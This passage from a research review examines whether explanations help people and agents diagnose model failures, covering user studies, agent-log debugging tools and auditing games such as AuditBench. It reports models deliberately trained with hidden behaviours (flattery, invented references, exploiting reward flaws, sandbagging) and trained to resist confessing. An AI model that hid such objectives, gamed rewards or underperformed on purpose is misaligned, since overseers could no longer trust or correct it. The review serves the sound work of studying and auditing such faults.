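Only two of the paper's 20 effects were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. At the 5 percent level, about one of 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. LIME, the closest of these methods to a saliency map, barely helped with text, though the margin of error includes a benefit of up to 10 points.

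The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, a range that includes zero. The composite explanation was among the highest rated but had no clear effect on accuracy. A team that chose explanations by asking users which they preferred could easily choose ones that don't improve accuracy.

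*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar doubt about explanations in words. In its experiment, 32 participants tried to distinguish samples from early and late in a model's training, using descriptions of what might have changed. Most descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features improved their accuracy, but only one description written by a language model did. The 277 answers were spread over 18 descriptions, so the result for any one description is uncertain. The experiment is still a reason to test failure reports drafted by a language model before relying on them.

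### Noticing a faulty model

A developer may need to notice that a model is faulty before trying to predict its behaviour. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The testers saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

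One of the faulty models relied on the background of the photograph. When the researchers examined such a model directly, its attribution maps highlighted the background, so in this respect the maps were faithful. But the testers were unsure how to interpret them. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the faulty one. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3.

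The testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but they based this judgment overwhelmingly on its wrong predictions. The maps could hardly have helped, because mislabelled examples produced nearly the same maps as correctly labelled ones. Without a comparison group that receives no maps, a researcher could credit the maps with a success that testers would have achieved from the predictions alone.

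Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues included such a group in a study of 200 people, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They told some participants which misleading cues a model might have learned and left the others to discover them. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each model, where 5 means "definitely".

| Explanation | Sound model, cue unknown | Faulty model, cue unknown | Sound model, cue known | Faulty model, cue known |
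|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a property the developer names in advance, such as a striped pattern. Only concept scores led participants to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when the cue was known. The researchers conclude that these explanations are ineffective for finding unknown cues, which seems right if success means rejecting the model. But SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the faulty model by a point compared with showing no explanation, without lowering it for the sound one. The maps apparently made people hesitate, which may lead a developer to run a better test.

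False alarms are a more serious problem. The researchers added a small text tag to images and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On the dog-breed task, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for similarity when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a developer who checked the map for the tag would find it in both cases.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this. Such a comparison can show that an explanation contains the information, but not whether a person will notice it.

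### Developers reading agents' logs

Newer studies use the logs of AI agents, which are closer to conversations than photographs are. Most test whether a display makes a log easier to understand. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered ten questions about recorded coding sessions. With a visual display, they got 95 percent right and averaged 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76 percent and 99.7 seconds with ordinary logs.

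Plain logs can be very hard to use. In the *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) study, five people searched 25 logs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. With a command-line viewer, they found the right log in 2 of 25 attempts. But a short program could find a repeated command, and the repetition doesn't by itself explain why the agent failed. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight participants with questions about an agent's activity, use of time and output files, as well as debugging. A display could help a great deal with the first three and not at all with debugging, so researchers should report these scores separately.

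The study most relevant to replay is *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). It presents AGDebugger, which lets developers edit an earlier message between agents and rerun the agents from there. Developers can therefore do by hand much of what a replay experiment does.

In the first part, six participants looked for errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. They had 15 minutes per run, and each used AGDebugger for one and a reduced version without editing for the other. They spent about 10 of those minutes reading before they tried an edit. Here too, preferences did not match performance, since participants described the errors equally well with both versions but five of the six preferred AGDebugger, mainly because they could edit messages.

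In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors found in the first part and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. Two succeeded. The participants gave the editing feature 4.9 out of 5 and made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. They had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, because agents' behaviour varies between runs. A tool that ran every edit 20 times and showed the failure rate would address this, though developers would have to wait longer for each answer.

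Even a good description of an error may not lead to a working fix. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of another debugging tool, acknowledges that its participants never tried the changes they proposed and that there was no agreed right answer to check their diagnoses against. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a design that avoids both problems. Twelve experts each received one of two reports on 250 recorded runs of an agent and had up to 90 minutes to change the agent's prompts and program. The researchers then scored the changed agent on 50 separate tasks. They also switched the underlying model from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, so a change tailored to one model would improve the score little.

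This design suits failures in dialogue because it rewards any fix that works, regardless of how the expert found it. It would need more than six people per group, because in groups that small one expert's skill can easily outweigh the difference between two reports. It would also need a group with no report, because comparing two reports can't show whether either is better than none.

### Auditing games with planted faults

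An auditor's task is often harder because nobody has identified a failed conversation. In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model and challenge auditors to find it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides one for language models.

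In earlier games, human teams looked for hidden problems in models. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 in which three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. In another, teams that could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

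Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing references. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and combined each way with two methods of stopping the model from confessing, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

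| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9 |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0 |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying as an assistant. This tool made almost no difference when the auditing agent had to write the prompts for it, partly because the agent did not use it at all in two thirds of the runs.

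Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. The Petri summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but distracted it from others. The agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them.

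In one of the planted faults, the model becomes much more enthusiastic from turn to turn. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery and missed the fault. A good description of how a conversation develops can therefore fail to help a reader who already has another explanation in mind.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can bring up good evidence without improving the auditor's conclusions. This gap is a reason not to judge saliency maps by their accuracy alone. Tools that worked on easy models often failed on hard ones. Across all tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

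Avoiding false accusations is an important part of auditing, but the scoring doesn't measure it. The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right, and every model in the collection has a planted fault, so the test can't show how often the agent would accuse a sound one. The judge models that marked turns in nearly every harmless conversation might have done well under these rules. A fairer test would allow one main accusation and include models with no planted fault.

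Planted faults also work with human auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a study in which machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in a paper written by an AI agent. Some have only the paper and its code, while others can also question an audit agent. Everyone receives the same errors, so neither group gets easier ones.

### A trial of maps and path reports

No published trial seems to compare turn-by-turn accounts with saliency maps on failures in dialogue. The nearest study, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested displays of a chatbot's internal activations on everyday users. The displays improved users' judgements of the model's behaviour by 0.34 to 0.49 standard deviations compared with no display. On overall evaluation, a display that followed the conversation did 0.32 standard deviations better than a static one based on a single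 turn. People without a display became more confident without becoming more accurate.

These effects are modest but useful, and the advantage of following the conversation is encouraging for path-based explanations. However, Karny and colleagues tested whether users could judge a chatbot's drift, and a developer who has to explain a failure needs different help.

A trial to settle the matter would divide developers at random into four groups and give all of them the same failed conversations.

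| Group | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcript only | How well people do without an explanation |
| 2 | Transcript and saliency map | The benefit of a cheap explanation |
| 3 | Transcript and path report | The benefit of an expensive one |
| 4 | Transcript and a deliberately wrong path report | Over-trust |

The researchers should plant the causes of the failures and confirm them with replays. Participants would then choose which of five changes to the conversation would lower the failure rate most. Asking them to name the influential turns would be unfair, because the path report lists those turns and participants would only have to copy them. The researchers would replay the conversation with each change beforehand and keep the results out of the report. For the tablets conversation, one option might be to replace A3 with a reply that suggests calling a pharmacist,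 and another might be to remove the word "plan" from U5.

The wrong report should look as careful as the right one. It could blame A1 for the missing warning and support this with false replay counts. All four groups should receive the same notice that any added material may contain mistakes, so that the fourth group is no more suspicious than the third. The researchers should explain the deception afterwards.

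The number of participants depends on how large an improvement matters. Suppose 40 percent of people choose correctly with a saliency map, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60 percent with a path report. With p_1 = 0.4 and p_2 = 0.6, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) ] / (p_2 − p_1)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person answers one question, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people per group and 380 for the whole trial. With six people per group, the same trial would detect the rise only about one time in ten.

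Each person could answer questions about several conversations, but their answers would be correlated, because some people are better at this than others. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With six conversations per person and a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's answers, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 2.5. Each group needs about 238 answers, which takes 40 people. If the answers were independent, 16 people would be enough.

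Answers about the same conversation are also correlated. Testing a thousand people on the same six failures would give a precise result for those six but little evidence about other failures. Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of correlation by resampling people and test items together when they computed their confidence intervals. A trial of path reports should do the same and use several dozen failures of different kinds.

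The fourth group's results show how accurate path reports would have to be in practice. Let a_0 be the share of correct answers with the transcript alone, a_1 the share with a right report and a_w the share with a wrong one. If a fraction r of reports are right, they help on average only when

r > (a_0 − a_w) / (a_1 − a_w)

Suppose the share is 0.40 with transcripts, 0.60 with a correct report and 0.10 with a wrong one. Reports then help only if r, the fraction that are correct, exceeds 0.30/0.50, or 60 percent. A team whose reports were correct half the time would do better to hand out transcripts. If a wrong report lowered the share only to 0.35, reports would help as long as more than 20 percent were correct.

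If groups 2 and 3 did equally well, developers should prefer the saliency map because it takes fewer resources to produce. If participants did better with the path report, the advantage might come from the replay results or from the way the report explains them. Adding a fifth group that receives the replay counts in a plain table would separate these two effects. In a smaller second stage, the best participants from each group could then try to fix the assistant, with their fixes tested on new conversations.

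### If language models read the transcripts

A fair objection to testing explanations on people is that people will seldom read transcripts. Language models already did most of the reading in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the auditor in AuditBench was an AI agent. A trial with 380 developers also takes months, and the models may have changed by the time it ends.

If a language model will read the explanations, researchers should test that model directly. Most of the same measures apply: the model can name causes, predict failure rates, propose fixes for unseen conversations and look for planted faults. Researchers should measure the computation used instead of the time taken, and they no longer need to measure how much the reader likes the explanation. Better-organised evidence may help models too. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a method that first arranges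 an agent's log as a graph came within three steps of the root cause in 54.13 percent of runs. Two simpler ways of having a model read the log did so in 13.20 and 18.81 percent.

Using a language model in place of a human reader is much riskier. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers with and without explanations. On several datasets, the models scored above 70 percent when given only a task description and the class names. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so a model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50 percent. To reach 70 percent, the models must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifiers' mistakes with no information about how the classifiers behaved. Explanations usually raised these scores a little.

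Hiding the class names did not solve the problem. The best explanation then only revealed what each hidden name meant and contained nothing about the classifier's reasoning. In a trial of path reports, a language model might likewise predict the assistant's response to a changed A3 because it would respond the same way itself. Poché and colleagues recommend choosing more test items on which the model under study is wrong, and including a control explanation that only leaks the answer. For dialogue, that control could be a one-line note naming the influential turn.

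Agreement among readers is also weaker evidence when all the readers are language models. Three of the models in that study agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions, so a second model's judgment may add little information to the first's.

People will probably still decide what to do with a model's findings, but they may not check those findings. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures in AI systems with and without help from AI agents. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent and widened the range of attacks they tried. But the auditors frequently accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. The group with the wrong report would therefore remain important even if a model did all the reading, because the person who approves the fix has to notice when the model has identified the wrong turn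 as the cause of the failure.
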